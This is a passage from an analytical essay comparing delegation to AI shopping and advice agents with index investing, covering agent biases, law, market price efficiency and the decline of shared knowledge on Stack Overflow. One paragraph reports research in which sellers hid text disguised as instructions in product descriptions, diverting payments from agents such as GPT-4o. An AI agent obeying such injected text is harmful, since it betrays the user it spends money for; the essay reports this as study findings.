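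All three agents preferred cheaper, better-rated products, but position also strongly affected their choices. The researchers estimate that a product Claude Sonnet 4 picked 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be picked about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly helped. Some choices were plain mistakes. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher than otherwise identical ones, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 about 15% of the time.

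The experiment has no human control group, so by Rothschild's standard these results don't show that people should do their own shopping. Allouah and colleagues note that people also favour the top of a page and products with endorsements. The agents' response to prices was also close to estimates for human shoppers, with a 1% price rise cutting demand by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%.

Neither paper tests models released after the fall of 2025, and companies have since brought out much stronger ones, but the papers' comparisons of older and newer models give some idea of which flaws will last. When one product was 1% cheaper than identical others, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63% of the time, while GPT-4.1 missed slightly cheaper items about 9% of the time. The newest models in the study also followed instructions about budget, colour and brand almost perfectly. But position bias remained,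 and when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Developers can train a model to find the cheapest of several identical staplers, but this bias may be harder to remove because a choice among eight decent staplers has no right answer to train towards. Some models were also still taking the first offer in late 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest models Bansal and colleagues tested, did so every time in some conditions.

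### What people expect an AI to choose

People deciding whether to delegate have to guess what the agent will do, and they seem to guess badly. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) paid 300 Americans to make nine economic choices, such as how much to bet or how much money to share with a stranger. The participants then predicted what an AI would choose on a user's behalf, and earned a bonus for coming close to GPT-4o's average answer.

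When given 100 tokens to share, people gave away 27 on average and predicted that the AI, GPT-4o, would give away 32. It gave away 49. In a bet with a 35% chance of tripling the stake, people staked 32 tokens out of 100 and predicted that the AI would stake 36, but it staked 12. In a prisoner's dilemma, 57% of people cooperated and the average prediction for the AI was 51%, but the AI cooperated 10% of the time. In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what the AI chose.

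People also expected the AI to share their tastes. Someone who staked ten tokens more than average in the riskier bet predicted, on average, that the AI would stake almost four more. Participants with more experience of AI weren't noticeably better at predicting the AI's choices. In a later experiment, 300 new participants predicted other people's choices instead of an AI's. They projected their own tastes to a similar degree, but their predictions were more accurate overall.

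He and colleagues build both errors into a model of when people delegate. A person's loss is the squared distance between the choice made and their ideal choice. Let B be the average squared gap between the AI's choice and what would suit the average person, and θ the distance between this person's tastes and the average. If the AI's errors average out to zero across problems, the true expected loss from delegating is B + θ². But people perceive only a fraction r of the AI's bias and assume that it shares a fraction ρ of their own peculiarities. So they delegate when

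r² × B + (1 − ρ)² × θ² < the smaller of V and c + N

V is the loss from choosing out of habit, c is the effort of looking into the choice, and N is the loss from whatever the person still gets wrong afterwards. With accurate beliefs, r is 1 and ρ is 0, but in the experiment r was between 0.08 and 0.20 and ρ was between 0.15 and 0.49.

In an invented example, B = 4, θ = 1, V = 10, c = 3 and N = 0. Delegating leaves this person 5 worse off and looking into the matter leaves them 3 worse off, so they should do the work themselves. But with r = 0.15 and ρ = 0.4, delegating appears to leave them only 0.0225 × 4 + 0.36 × 1 = 0.45 worse off, so they delegate.

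In the model, a better AI can also leave people worse off. Suppose r is 0.5, the person has average tastes, and looking into the matter isn't worth the effort. If B is 44, the person expects to lose 11 by delegating, so they stick with habit and lose 10. If developers reduce B to 36, the person expects to lose 9 by delegating, so they delegate, but they actually lose 36.

A newer agent with better instructions could do much better than GPT-4o, which had to answer without reasoning first and knew nothing about the user's tastes. The researchers accept that the gap between people's expectations and AI choices may narrow, but they think people will keep projecting their own tastes onto an AI, because that error doesn't depend on what the AI does. Index investors avoid this problem because the list of what a fund will buy is public, so they don't have to predict it.

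### Which of the safeguards agents have

Some agent tasks are as easy to check as an index fund. If a user asks for a blue mousepad under $15, they can see from the order whether the agent complied. Whether the agent got a good deal is much harder to tell, because the user doesn't see the price a better agent would have got. Suppose a weak agent costs its user $2.50 per purchase, about the difference in Project Deal, and luck moves prices by $15 either way (an invented figure). By the two-standard-error test from the last section, the user would need (2 × 15/2.5)² = 144 purchases to notice the loss. By then, an update may have changed how the model behaves. Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or independent testers publish profiles of how each agent responds to prices, positions and labels, so that users don't have to find out for themselves.

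The law also does less to keep an AI agent loyal. A fund manager must put investors' interests first, and so must many other human agents, such as lawyers. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) analyzes AI agents using agency law, the body of law that covers these relationships. But a program isn't a legal person, so it can't owe anyone a duty or pay damages. Any duty has to fall on the company that makes or runs the agent, or on the user. Shahidi and colleagues say it is unsettled whether the people who carelessly delegated to an agent or relied on its output should pay for the harm it does, or whether the companies that develop or deploy it should pay even if they weren't at fault. The European Union's 2024 product liability directive extends liability to software and its updates, but it covers only injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone whose agent merely overpaid couldn't use it to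 recover the money.

Loyalty is also hard to build into an agent. Companies already sell agents that deal with outsiders. Pine AI's agent, for example, negotiates bills over the phone. According to *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026), such an agent has to protect its user's private information, hold its position under pressure, and turn down requests the user didn't authorise, without becoming so defensive that it refuses the user's own requests.

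Who pays for the agent also matters. Index investors pay the manager through the fund's fee. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to be cheap, because software costs almost nothing to copy, and think companies may give them away and earn money from advertising. A shopping site can also supply its own agent, which they call a "bowling-shoe" agent because customers borrow it on the premises. They warn that it may steer customers towards whatever suits the site. Rothschild thinks advertising could lead firms either to pay for access to customers whom their products don't suit, or to spend the money on better products and on proving their quality.

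In experiments by Allouah and colleagues, if a product had a 10% chance of being picked by an AI agent, a "Sponsored" label lowered that chance to between 8% and 9%, while an "Overall Pick" label from the shopping site raised it to between 20% and 43%. The site therefore has a lot of influence over what agents buy. Sellers can also influence agents by rewording their product descriptions, without paying anyone. When the researchers had a second AI rewrite one product's description without inventing features, the product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model did the shopping. Most rewrites had no significant effect, but a few raised market share by more than 15 points.

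Some sellers will go further and lie. In Bansal and colleagues' market, some businesses' descriptions included fake awards or text disguised as instructions to the agent. These tactics almost never worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but with GPT-4o and two smaller open models, the fake instructions often diverted every payment to the dishonest business.

Switching agents can be easy, at least when users bring their own instead of using a site's. But the main handicap of the agents in Project Swap was having too little information about their users, so an agent that has learned someone's tastes over several years will have an advantage over a new one. Index funds don't need information about their investors, so investors don't have the same reason to stay with a fund. People who can't tell that their agent is weak, like those with Haiku in Project Deal, also have little reason to switch.

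The last difference is that a company can't stop index funds from buying its shares on an open exchange, whereas a shopping site can try to keep agents out through its terms of service, a file that tells automated visitors which pages to avoid, or a lawsuit. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works for Amazon, present both sides. Platforms pay to collect and check the information that outside agents use for free, and they may invest less in it if nobody compensates them. Agent makers reply that such restrictions can be a way to shut out competitors. Charging for access is a possible compromise, and the internet company Cloudflare already lets websites bill automated visitors for each page they fetch.

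An agent can get around some of these barriers by clicking through a site as a person would. Rothschild doesn't expect that to last, because it is unreliable and businesses are already working to stop it. He expects people's own agents to deal directly with businesses' agents instead. That requires platforms to let outside agents in, and he warns that if platforms refuse, they will keep a disproportionate share of the gains.

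## What happens to share prices when fewer investors do research

Index funds rely on share prices that other investors' research helps to set. An investor who works out that a company is worth more than its share price buys the shares, which pushes the price up towards that value. Active funds pay for much of this research, so prices could become less accurate as savers leave them. But inaccurate prices also make research more profitable, which should draw some investors back to it. How much indexing harms prices depends largely on how strongly those profits attract investors back.

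### Why prices can't contain everything

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) argues that a market can't reach a stable state if prices reveal everything and research costs money. Suppose share prices already contained everything that anyone could find out. Investors who paid for research would learn nothing that the price didn't reveal, so they would all stop paying and just read the price. But then prices would contain no information, and the first person to research a company could easily profit.

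Real markets avoid this because people also trade for reasons unrelated to a company's value, such as needing cash for a house. Someone who sees a price rise can't tell whether researchers have found good news or fewer people than usual are selling. The price therefore reveals only part of what researchers know, and they can profit from the rest.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, part of a share's future payoff can be learned by paying a cost c, and nobody can foresee the other part. Let V_R be the variance of the payoff (a measure of how uncertain it is) for someone who has done the research, V_P the variance for someone who only reads the price, and a the strength of investors' dislike of risk. Investors are equally happy to do research or go without it when

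V_P / V_R = e^(2ac)

The price works like a noisy report of what researchers know. If research can remove a variance of R, and the noise in the price has a variance of N, then

V_P = V_R + R × N/(R + N)

The noise in share prices is proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the fraction of investors who do research, so halving that fraction makes the noise four times as large.

Suppose the payoff has a variance of 200, research removes 100 of it, leaving V_R at 100, and research costs enough for e^(2ac) to be 1.25 (all invented figures). Investors take up research until V_P falls to 125, when N is about 33. Prices then reveal three quarters of what research can find. Suppose a fifth of investors are doing research at that point. If half of them quit, N rises to about 133 and V_P to about 157. This doubles the most an investor would pay for research, ln(V_P/V_R)/(2a), but research costs the same as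 before. Other investors therefore take it up until V_P is back at 125.

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, more random trading leaves prices exactly as informative as before. The extra trading makes prices noisier at first, but it also makes research more profitable, so enough investors start doing research to cancel the added noise.

The original model has no index funds. Coles, Heath and Ringgenberg (2022), in *On Index Investing*, added them by letting investors choose between indexing, trading actively on what prices reveal, and trading actively while also paying for research. Their formula for how closely prices track value contains neither the number of index investors nor the cost of indexing. In the example above, four fifths of investors could move into index funds without making prices any worse, provided that everyone left did research. (Coles and colleagues conclude that total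 research falls as indexing grows, because a constant fraction of a shrinking active group pays for it. If the amount of random trading stays fixed, Grossman and Stiglitz's condition would seem to keep total research constant instead.)

These results assume that anyone can take up research at the same cost and will do so as soon as it pays. They also depend on researchers being able to trade on what they learn before others know it. People who work out answers that an AI system could repeat usually don't have that reward. Even in the stock market, a fund needs time to hire analysts, its rules may forbid it from buying the shares they recommend, and its managers may not notice that competitors have stopped doing research. The theory gives the direction of the correction, but its strength has to be measured.

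### How strongly investors respond to each other

*How Competitive Is the Stock Market?* (Haddad, Huebner and Loualiche, 2025) uses demand elasticity to measure how a decline in investor research affects share prices. Demand elasticity is how much investors change their holdings of a share when its price moves. An investor with an elasticity of 2 buys about 2% more of a share when its price falls by 1%. An index fund has an elasticity of zero because it holds the same fraction of a company at any price. When demand is less elastic, a given trade moves the price further. If the market elasticity for a company's shares is E and every investor wants to hold 1% more of them, the price has to rise by about 1/E percent.

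Their model lets each active investor respond to the others:

investor's elasticity = B − χ × E

B is the investor's baseline elasticity, E is the average elasticity of everyone in the market, weighted by their holdings, and χ (chi) is the strength of the response. If χ is positive, investors trade more aggressively when others trade less. When a fraction p of the market is passive and active investors are all alike, E must equal (1 − p) × (B − χE), so

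E = (1 − p) × B / (1 + χ(1 − p))

Suppose that B is 3 and the passive share rises from 20% to 40%.

| Response strength χ | Market elasticity at 20% passive | Market elasticity at 40% passive | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 1.80 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 11% |
| 20 | 0.141 | 0.138 | 2% |

With a response strength of 2, each remaining active investor's elasticity rises from about 1.15 to 1.36, which makes up for more than half of the elasticity the market lost. Only a very strong response would make up for nearly all of it.

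Haddad and colleagues estimated χ from the quarterly reports that institutions managing more than $100 million must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their data run from 2001 to 2020 and cover about 80% of the US market by value. An investor may trade a share aggressively by temperament or because the share's other owners don't. To separate these two causes, the researchers compared how the same institution trades different shares, each of which has a different mix of other owners.

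A fad for a company can change both who owns it and how they trade it. Haddad and colleagues therefore predicted each company's mix of owners from the range of shares that each institution usually buys, which often depends on rules set in advance. With the predicted mix, the estimated response was about 3, and it stayed between 2.3 and 3.3 in about a dozen variations of the method. It almost disappeared when they used the actual mix. The estimate is reliable only if an institution's usual range of shares is unrelated to such fads.

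A response strength of 3 offsets about two thirds of the direct effect of a shift to passive investing. Under the researchers' broad definition of passive investing, active investors' share of the market fell from 81% to 59% over the period, and they conclude that this made demand for individual shares 11% less elastic. (Using those percentages in the formula above gives about 10%. The published figure comes from an approximation.) If only index mutual funds and ETFs count as passive, the reduction is about 6%. Earlier drafts gave larger effects. Haddad and colleagues' 2021 draft used a response strength of 1.7, which offset half the direct effect and left demand 15% less elastic. Their 2022 draft used a strength of 2.2, which offset 60%, though the abstract still gave a reduction in elasticity of about 15%.

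The published paper's model implies that an extra dollar spent on a company's shares used to add about $2.50 to its market value, and that the growth of passive investing raised this to about $2.80. That is a noticeable change but hardly a breakdown of the market. The $2.80 estimate may be too high, because it assumes that the investors who became passive were typical active investors. If savers mostly left funds that already held something close to the index, the increase was smaller.

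Indexing also can't explain most of the fall in average elasticity over those years, from 0.41 to 0.27. That drop of about a third is roughly three times the effect the researchers attribute to passive investing. Much of the rest came from active investors, who became more responsive to prices until about 2007 and then much less so. Some of them have moved closer to their benchmarks, as closet indexers do.

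In some theories, χ would be negative because active traders rely on each other to be able to buy and sell without moving the price too far, so when some leave, others trade less. Haddad and colleagues find that χ is positive, which means the incentive to fill the gap is stronger. But that incentive may weaken if active management is concentrated in fewer firms. In *Institutional Ownership Concentration and Informational Efficiency*, Xiong, Yang and Zheng used mergers between active investors to study this, and found that more concentrated ownership led active investors to trade more cautiously and put less information into prices.

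### Less research with no visible harm

Elasticity is only indirect evidence of how much information prices contain. Prices can move more in response to each trade and still track companies' value fairly well. Haddad and colleagues found that shares with more elastic demand were less volatile, but their estimates were too imprecise to show whether prices were also more informative. Other researchers have tried to measure the information in prices directly, and their results conflict.

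Coles and colleagues studied companies near the line between the Russell 1000 and Russell 2000 from 2007 to 2016. A company now has to move well past that line to change index, so they took companies within 100 places of the points where a switch happens and compared those that just switched with those that just didn't. They followed each company for a year before and after. Index funds' stake grew by about 2.1% of a company's shares when it dropped into the Russell 2000, and shrank by about 1% of its shares when it rose into the Russell 1000. Active funds' holdings moved the other way by similar amounts.

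Research fell when index ownership rose. Daily requests for a company's filings on the regulator's website dropped from about 205 to 159, and the number of analyst reports fell by about a tenth. Both drops are only weakly significant. Requests and analyst reports both increased at companies where index ownership fell, and that evidence is stronger. Google searches followed the same pattern, but their drop when index ownership rose was too small to rule out chance.

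But the researchers found no change in how efficient prices were. One of their tests uses the variance ratio. If each day's price change is unrelated to the last, the variance of price changes over four days should be four times the variance over one day:

variance ratio = variance over 4 days / (4 × variance over 1 day)

A ratio of 1 means that past price changes don't help to predict the next one. The ratio falls below 1 if prices tend to overshoot and then come back, and rises above 1 if they take several days to adjust to news. For example, if the one-day variance is 2 and the four-day variance is 6.4, the ratio is 6.4 / (4 × 2) = 0.8, a sign of overshooting. Coles and colleagues measured how far each company's ratio was from 1, and found that moving a company to a different index made no significant difference. They also found no change in how long prices kept drifting after earnings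 announcements, or in a score based on well-known patterns of mispricing.

Coles and colleagues conclude that indexing doesn't undermine price efficiency, because the remaining investors adjust. Their method has changed, however. The first version of their paper, from 2017, made a different comparison around the same Russell lines. It found that prices strayed further from a random walk in companies with more index investors, but it found no harm to long-term efficiency. They also point out that switching indexes can affect a company in other ways. For instance, an analyst who covers only the Russell 1000 will stop following a company that leaves it, whoever owns the shares.

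### Less information before earnings

*Passive Ownership and Price Informativeness* (Sammon, 2025) examines how much of the news in companies' earnings is reflected in share prices before it is announced. If investors have done their research, most of the price movement should come before the day of the announcement, and if they haven't, more of it comes on that day.

Suppose a share gains 5% over the month ending on the day of a good announcement. If it had gained 4% by the day before, its price then was 1.04/1.05, or 99%, of the price after the announcement. If it had gained only 1%, the ratio is 1.01/1.05, or 96%. Sammon uses this ratio for good news and its inverse for bad news, so a lower number always means that less of the news was already reflected in the price.

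Sammon estimates that the growth of passive ownership over 30 years reduced the information in prices ahead of earnings by about a quarter of its average level. In Sammon's 2022 slides, based on an earlier version with data from 1990 to 2018, a rise of 15 percentage points in passive ownership went with a fall of 0.7 percentage points in the pre-announcement measure, about half of its decline between the 1990s and the 2010s. Earnings days also accounted for a larger part of each year's price swings. The same rise in passive ownership went with about 1.7 fewer analyst estimates per company, compared with an average of 8.6, which fits the drop in research that Coles and colleagues found.

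These figures could reflect other differences between heavily and lightly indexed companies, so Sammon also studied companies that joined the S&P 500 or moved between the Russell indexes. In both cases, share prices reflected less of the earnings news before it was announced. But some of the S&P 500 estimates are implausibly large. One implies that a 15-point rise in passive ownership would increase earnings-day volatility by almost twice as much as it actually rose. Joining the S&P 500 probably changes more about a company than how much of it index funds own.

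If share prices anticipate less news, research should be more profitable, and there are signs that it is. In the 2022 version, the shares of heavily indexed companies reacted about twice as strongly to earnings news, so an investor who worked out the news in advance could have made more money from it. But options that cover earnings announcements had also become more expensive, so traders apparently saw more risk around the announcements. A fund that is right about a company can still lose money if the price moves against it first. This risk could explain why the correction in Grossman and Stiglitz's model is only partial in practice.

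### Why these results can differ

Sammon and Coles et al. both studied companies that switched Russell indexes, over nearly the same years, so the choice of companies can't explain much of their disagreement. I think their different measures explain more of it. The variance ratio tests whether price changes follow a predictable pattern, and price changes can be unpredictable even when prices contain very little information.

 

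A company that nobody researches could have a share price that moves only on the four days a year when it reports earnings, each time by the right amount. One day's change would not help predict the next, so the variance ratio would be about 1. But the price would be out of date for most of each quarter, and Sammon's measure would detect that.

The size of the change in index ownership also matters. Coles and colleagues calculate that their tests, which are quite sensitive, could reliably detect an effect of between a sixth and a third of a standard deviation. But they tested a change in index ownership of only one or two percentage points. Sammon estimates that the whole 30-year rise had an effect of about a sixth of a standard deviation. If that rise was roughly 15 points, the proportional effect of a two-point change would be about a forty-fifth of a standard deviation, far too small for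 those tests to detect. This comparison is rough because the two papers measure different things, but the lack of a detectable effect from a two-point change is weak evidence that a rise several times larger did no harm. Coles and colleagues argue that the size of the change is irrelevant, but they base this on their model, not their data.

*More Risk, More Information*, by Buss and Sundaresan, describes a way for passive ownership to make prices more informative. Index funds buy a company's shares whatever the price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money. The company then takes more risks, its profits become harder to predict, and active investors have more reason to study it. If this effect and Sammon's are both real, the net result could differ between groups of companies.

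Because researchers disagree about how indexing affects prices, they also disagree about how far it can grow. In Pedersen's account, the growing rewards for active investors eventually stop the passive share from rising. *Powering Past Peak Passive* (2024), a research review for which an investment advisers' trade group paid for journal access, accepts that prices tend to be less efficient when more investing is passive. But it notes that many other things also affect efficiency, so the market may not settle at a balance between active and passive investing as easily as the theory implies.

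### The vanishing jump on joining the S&P 500

If demand for shares has become less elastic, forced buying by index funds should move prices more than it used to. Yet Greenwood and Sammon found that the price jump when a company joins the S&P 500 has almost disappeared, as has the drop when a company leaves. According to CXO Advisory's *Revisiting Effects of S&P 500 Additions and Deletions*, which summarises their work, companies leaving the index lost 16.1% in the 1990s and only 0.6% between 2010 and 2020.

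This differs greatly from Haddad and colleagues' estimates. The speaker in State Street's talk *Disappearing Index Effect* (2023) estimates that the money tracking the S&P 500 makes up at least 8% of the index's value, and perhaps as much as 13%. If trackers have to buy 8% of a company, and each dollar they spend adds $2.50 to its market value, the price should rise by about 20%, but it rises by only about 1%.

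This may be partly because many companies join the S&P 500 from the S&P 400, an index of mid-sized companies with its own tracker funds. When a company moves up, those funds sell its shares while S&P 500 trackers buy them, so the net purchase is much smaller than 8%. Vijh and Wang (2022) find that institutions own a growing share of S&P 400 companies, and that belonging to that index has become more valuable relative to belonging to the S&P 500.

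Traders who buy the shares beforehand, as Pedersen describes, also help meet the trackers' demand. Sammon's slides show how large this trade can be. When the technology company Lumentum moved between the Russell indexes in June 2020, ETFs tracking those indexes had to trade about 2.5 million of its shares. About 12.6 million changed hands on the day of the move, compared with 1.5 million on an average day. Some of the difference came from other investors who follow the index without being index funds, but the date was public, so anyone could prepare for it.

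So the vanishing jump shows that markets have become good at handling large trades that everyone expects. It shows much less about how they handle unexpected ones, and almost nothing about research, because a trader who profits from an index change needs to know the index provider's rules, not what the company is worth.

### Who bears the cost of worse prices

A saver who holds the whole market has little reason to worry if some shares are too expensive and others too cheap, because the errors roughly cancel. The errors are more likely to hurt companies competing for investors' money and people who use individual prices to make decisions.

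The errors may not cancel entirely, however. In *Passive Investing and the Rise of Mega-Firms*, Jiang, Vayanos and Zheng find that money flowing into index funds raises the prices of the largest companies most, even though an index fund buys the same fraction of every company. Haddad and colleagues' estimates suggest one reason may be that demand is less elastic for large companies. This is partly because the same institution responds less to price changes in a large company than in a small one. In July 2021 the five biggest US companies made up about 18% of the market. A manager whom clients judge against an index takes a big risk by holding much more or less of them than the index does, so few investors are ready to sell when index funds buy, and the price has to rise further. But Dimensional found that index funds own a smaller share of the ten largest companies than of other large ones,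 which suggests that index funds aren't the main reason those companies became so big.

Companies may suffer when their share prices become less informative, because managers learn from those prices. If a company's shares fall after it announces a takeover, investors may have seen a problem that its managers missed. *Passive Ownership and Investment Efficiency*, a 2024 conference paper, examines whether indexing weakens this kind of learning, and notes that existing evidence doesn't settle whether the effect is negative or positive. Buss and Sundaresan's argument implies that managers should learn more from prices, while Sammon's implies that they should learn less.

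Bennett, Stulz and Wang studied companies that joined the S&P 500 between 1997 and 2017. After they joined, the companies' share prices became less informative and their profits fell relative to their assets. Their payouts to shareholders also became more like those of other companies in the index. It is hard to know how much of this indexing caused, because companies often join after an unusually good period, and profits tend to fall after such periods anyway.

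Some of the clearest evidence of harm comes from commodity markets, where many firms look to prices to decide how much to produce and when to buy materials. Investors began putting large sums into commodity indexes around 2004. In *The Economic Impact of Index Investing*, Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Sovich compared firms that depend on commodities in those indexes with firms that depend on other commodities, and found that the first group went on to make worse production decisions. The result may not carry over to shares, because commodity index investors mostly hold contracts for future delivery and they brought new money into a fairly small market. But the firms that made worse decisions hadn't chosen to index anything themselves and had only relied on prices that other people's investments had made less informative.

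## What happens to shared knowledge when AI does the working out

An investor who works out what a company is worth can profit by trading before others do, but a programmer who works out why some software crashes and posts the answer online usually earns nothing from the strangers who read it. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens to such unpaid knowledge when AI does the working out. In the model, people add to shared knowledge only as a by-product of solving their own problems, so they add less when AI solves those problems for them. The model covers AI that advises people about their own situation, whether or not it also acts for them.

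### How effort feeds general knowledge

General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone in a field. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one person's case. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that a good decision needs both. A doctor who understands the disease but hasn't examined the patient may do a little good, but one who knows the symptoms without understanding the disease can't help.

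In each period of the model, a new group of people estimate two numbers. One is the same for everybody and stands for general knowledge, and the other is specific to the person. An estimate counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. Let X be the precision of what everyone knows about the shared number (one divided by the variance of the error), and Y the precision of what a person knows about their own number. The chance of getting the shared number right is

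G(X) = 2Φ(√X) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A precision of 1 gives a 68% chance and a precision of 4 gives 95%. The same formula with Y gives the chance of getting one's own number right. Someone who makes an effort e can expect

payoff = b × G(X) + (1 − b) × G(X) × G(Y) − e^α/α

Here b is the value of getting only the shared number right, and α (greater than 1) sets how steeply the cost of effort rises.

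Effort gives people a private signal about their own case, and AI advice gives them another, so Y = Y₀ + ke + A. Y₀ is what a person knows at the start, k is how much a unit of effort teaches, and A is the accuracy of the AI. People add effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in:

(1 − b) × G(X) × k × g(Y) = e^(α−1)

The function g is the slope of G, and G flattens as Y grows. More accurate AI advice therefore makes effort less worthwhile, because someone who already knows their own case well gains little from learning more about it. Greater general knowledge has the opposite effect, because it helps people use what they learn.

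Each person's effort also produces a thin public signal about the shared number, which later groups can use. If E is everyone's combined effort and λ is how much of it becomes public, general knowledge changes from one period to the next by the rule

X(t+1)⁻¹ = (X(t) + λE(t))⁻¹ + Σ²

New diseases and new software make old knowledge less accurate, so general knowledge shrinks unless people keep adding to it. But nobody considers what their effort adds to general knowledge when deciding how hard to work, because one person's contribution is too small to notice. AI advice improves what people know about their own situations but adds nothing to general knowledge.

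### One rise in AI accuracy

Suppose b is 0, k and Y₀ are 1, α is 2, Σ² is 0.2, and λE is 100 times the typical person's effort (all invented). Without AI, effort settles at 0.193 and X at 4.12.

Now an AI with an accuracy of 3 arrives. People have less need to study their own case, so effort drops at once to 0.025. They still have all the general knowledge earlier groups built up, and their payoff jumps from 0.68 to 0.91. But they add only about 2.5 to general knowledge, down from 19.3, so the next group starts with an X of 2.86. With less general knowledge to build on, that group has slightly less reason to put in effort, and X falls further before settling at 2.45. The payoff settles at 0.84, lower than the 0.91 when the AI arrived but still higher than the 0.68 without it.

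| AI accuracy | Long-run effort | Long-run X | Chance of getting the shared number right | Chance of getting one's own number right | Payoff when the AI arrives | Long-run payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.193 | 4.12 | 96% | 73% | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 2.45 | 88% | 96% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.0008 | 0.60 | 56% | 99.7% | 0.96 | 0.56 |

With an accuracy of 8, people end up worse off than if the AI had never existed, even though any one person would lose by giving it up. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that if people start out knowing a little about their own case (a Y₀ of at least 0.41), the payoff at the high-knowledge steady state rises with accuracy up to some point and falls beyond it. That point can be zero, in which case any increase in accuracy lowers the payoff.

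### When general knowledge collapses

In the example, general knowledge shrinks but never disappears. Whether it can disappear depends mainly on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward, called the elasticity of effort. In the model, this elasticity equals 1/(α − 1), and the critical value is 4.

Suppose general knowledge, X, is already scarce and falls to a quarter of its former level. The effort needed to maintain it is proportional to X², so the effort needed falls to a sixteenth. The effort people choose to make is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is 2, they make a quarter of their former effort, which is more than enough, and general knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, they make only a sixty-fourth, and general knowledge keeps shrinking.

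So when the elasticity is below 4, general knowledge stays at zero only if it starts there. Any positive amount grows or shrinks towards a single positive level, which more accurate AI lowers. When the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge can settle either at a high level or at zero, with a tipping point in between. More accurate AI raises the tipping point. Beyond a certain accuracy, the high level disappears and general knowledge falls to zero wherever it started.

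The most beneficial accuracy may be uncomfortably close to that threshold. Acemoglu and colleagues show that in very large communities, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the threshold. Collapse of this kind requires α to be below 1.25, so the best accuracy is more than 80% of the threshold, and a regulator who exceeded the best accuracy by 25% would pass the threshold.

MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes a temporary ban on AI advice, which would let general knowledge recover, followed by a permanent cap on the advice's accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, think this is politically hopeless, because no developer wants to make its own product worse and countries would have to agree on a limit. They prefer the model's other remedy, pooling what people learn more effectively, for example through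 professional bodies and open archives.

Kallel and El Louadi also point out that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends. A value above 4 means that a 10% cut in the reward for learning would reduce effort by more than a third. That seems unlikely for doctors or engineers, who have licences and reputations to protect, but it could be true of people who learn something only to get a task done. Researchers could compare teams that receive AI assistants at different times, but this would measure public contributions, which isn't quite the same as measuring effort to learn. People have feared for human knowledge at least since Socrates complained about writing, and so far they have mostly been wrong, but unlike writing, which stores the results of reasoning, AI can do the reasoning itself.

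### Why share prices recover and general knowledge may not

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model of share prices, research becomes more profitable when other investors stop doing it, but in the knowledge model, learning becomes less rewarding when other people stop. If X falls from 4.12 to 0.60 in the example above, the reward for a given bit of effort falls by about two fifths.

Investors who research the same company compete for the same profit, whereas medical students benefit from what earlier doctors worked out. Without that knowledge, they would learn less from examining a patient. An investor who did the research also profits when the share price rises, but nobody in the knowledge model is paid for adding to X.

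The difference is less sharp than the two models suggest. Haddad and colleagues estimated that active investors offset only about two thirds of the direct effect of passive investing, so the market's correction is incomplete. General knowledge has a tipping point only if effort is very elastic. But even when effort is less elastic, a loss of general knowledge discourages some learning, which makes the eventual loss bigger, whereas a loss of research in the market encourages more research.

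### The decline of Stack Overflow

The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) examines how the site changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Posts had already fallen from about 110,000 a week in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, so a further drop wouldn't be enough to show that ChatGPT was the cause.

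They therefore compared it with four similar sites that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were for programmers in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable, and two were for mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT did badly at the time. Their equation was

log(posts) = site effect + week effect + β × (1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT, otherwise 0)

The site effect accounts for differences in size between sites, and the week effect accounts for anything that hit all the sites at once, such as a holiday. They estimated β at −0.163. Since e^(−0.163) is about 0.85, Stack Overflow lost an average of 15% of its posts over six months, relative to the other sites. By the end of April 2023 the loss had reached about 25%. The true effect is probably larger, because the comparison sites may have lost some posts to ChatGPT too.

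The share of posts that readers voted down hardly changed, so ChatGPT had not simply replaced the worst questions either. Relative to the comparison sites, posting fell by a little over a fifth among users who had posted between 1 and 100 times, by about 15% among those with more than 100 posts, and by 8% among first-time posters.

People have since almost stopped asking questions on the site. Monthly new questions peaked at 207,169 in March 2014, then fell to 109,120 in November 2022, 17,915 in December 2024 and 969 in September 2026, according to Cornelißen's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026). Meanwhile, the share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025 in the survey reported in Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Researchers can no longer repeat the original comparison, because capable AI is now also available in Russia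 and China and for mathematics. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, instead compared the site with its own earlier trend and found about 80% fewer questions than expected after three years. This comparison is weaker because it can't rule out other causes that arose after 2022.

Han and colleagues also found that easy questions on well-covered topics disappeared fastest. In a sample of questions about the programming language Python, the share of basic questions fell from 33% to 7%, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The loss may therefore matter less than it seems from the totals, because the hundredth question about how to write a loop adds little to what programmers know. But advanced questions became rarer too. If 15 of every 100 expected questions would have been advanced, and only 20 questions now appear, about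 11 of those 20 (54%) are advanced.

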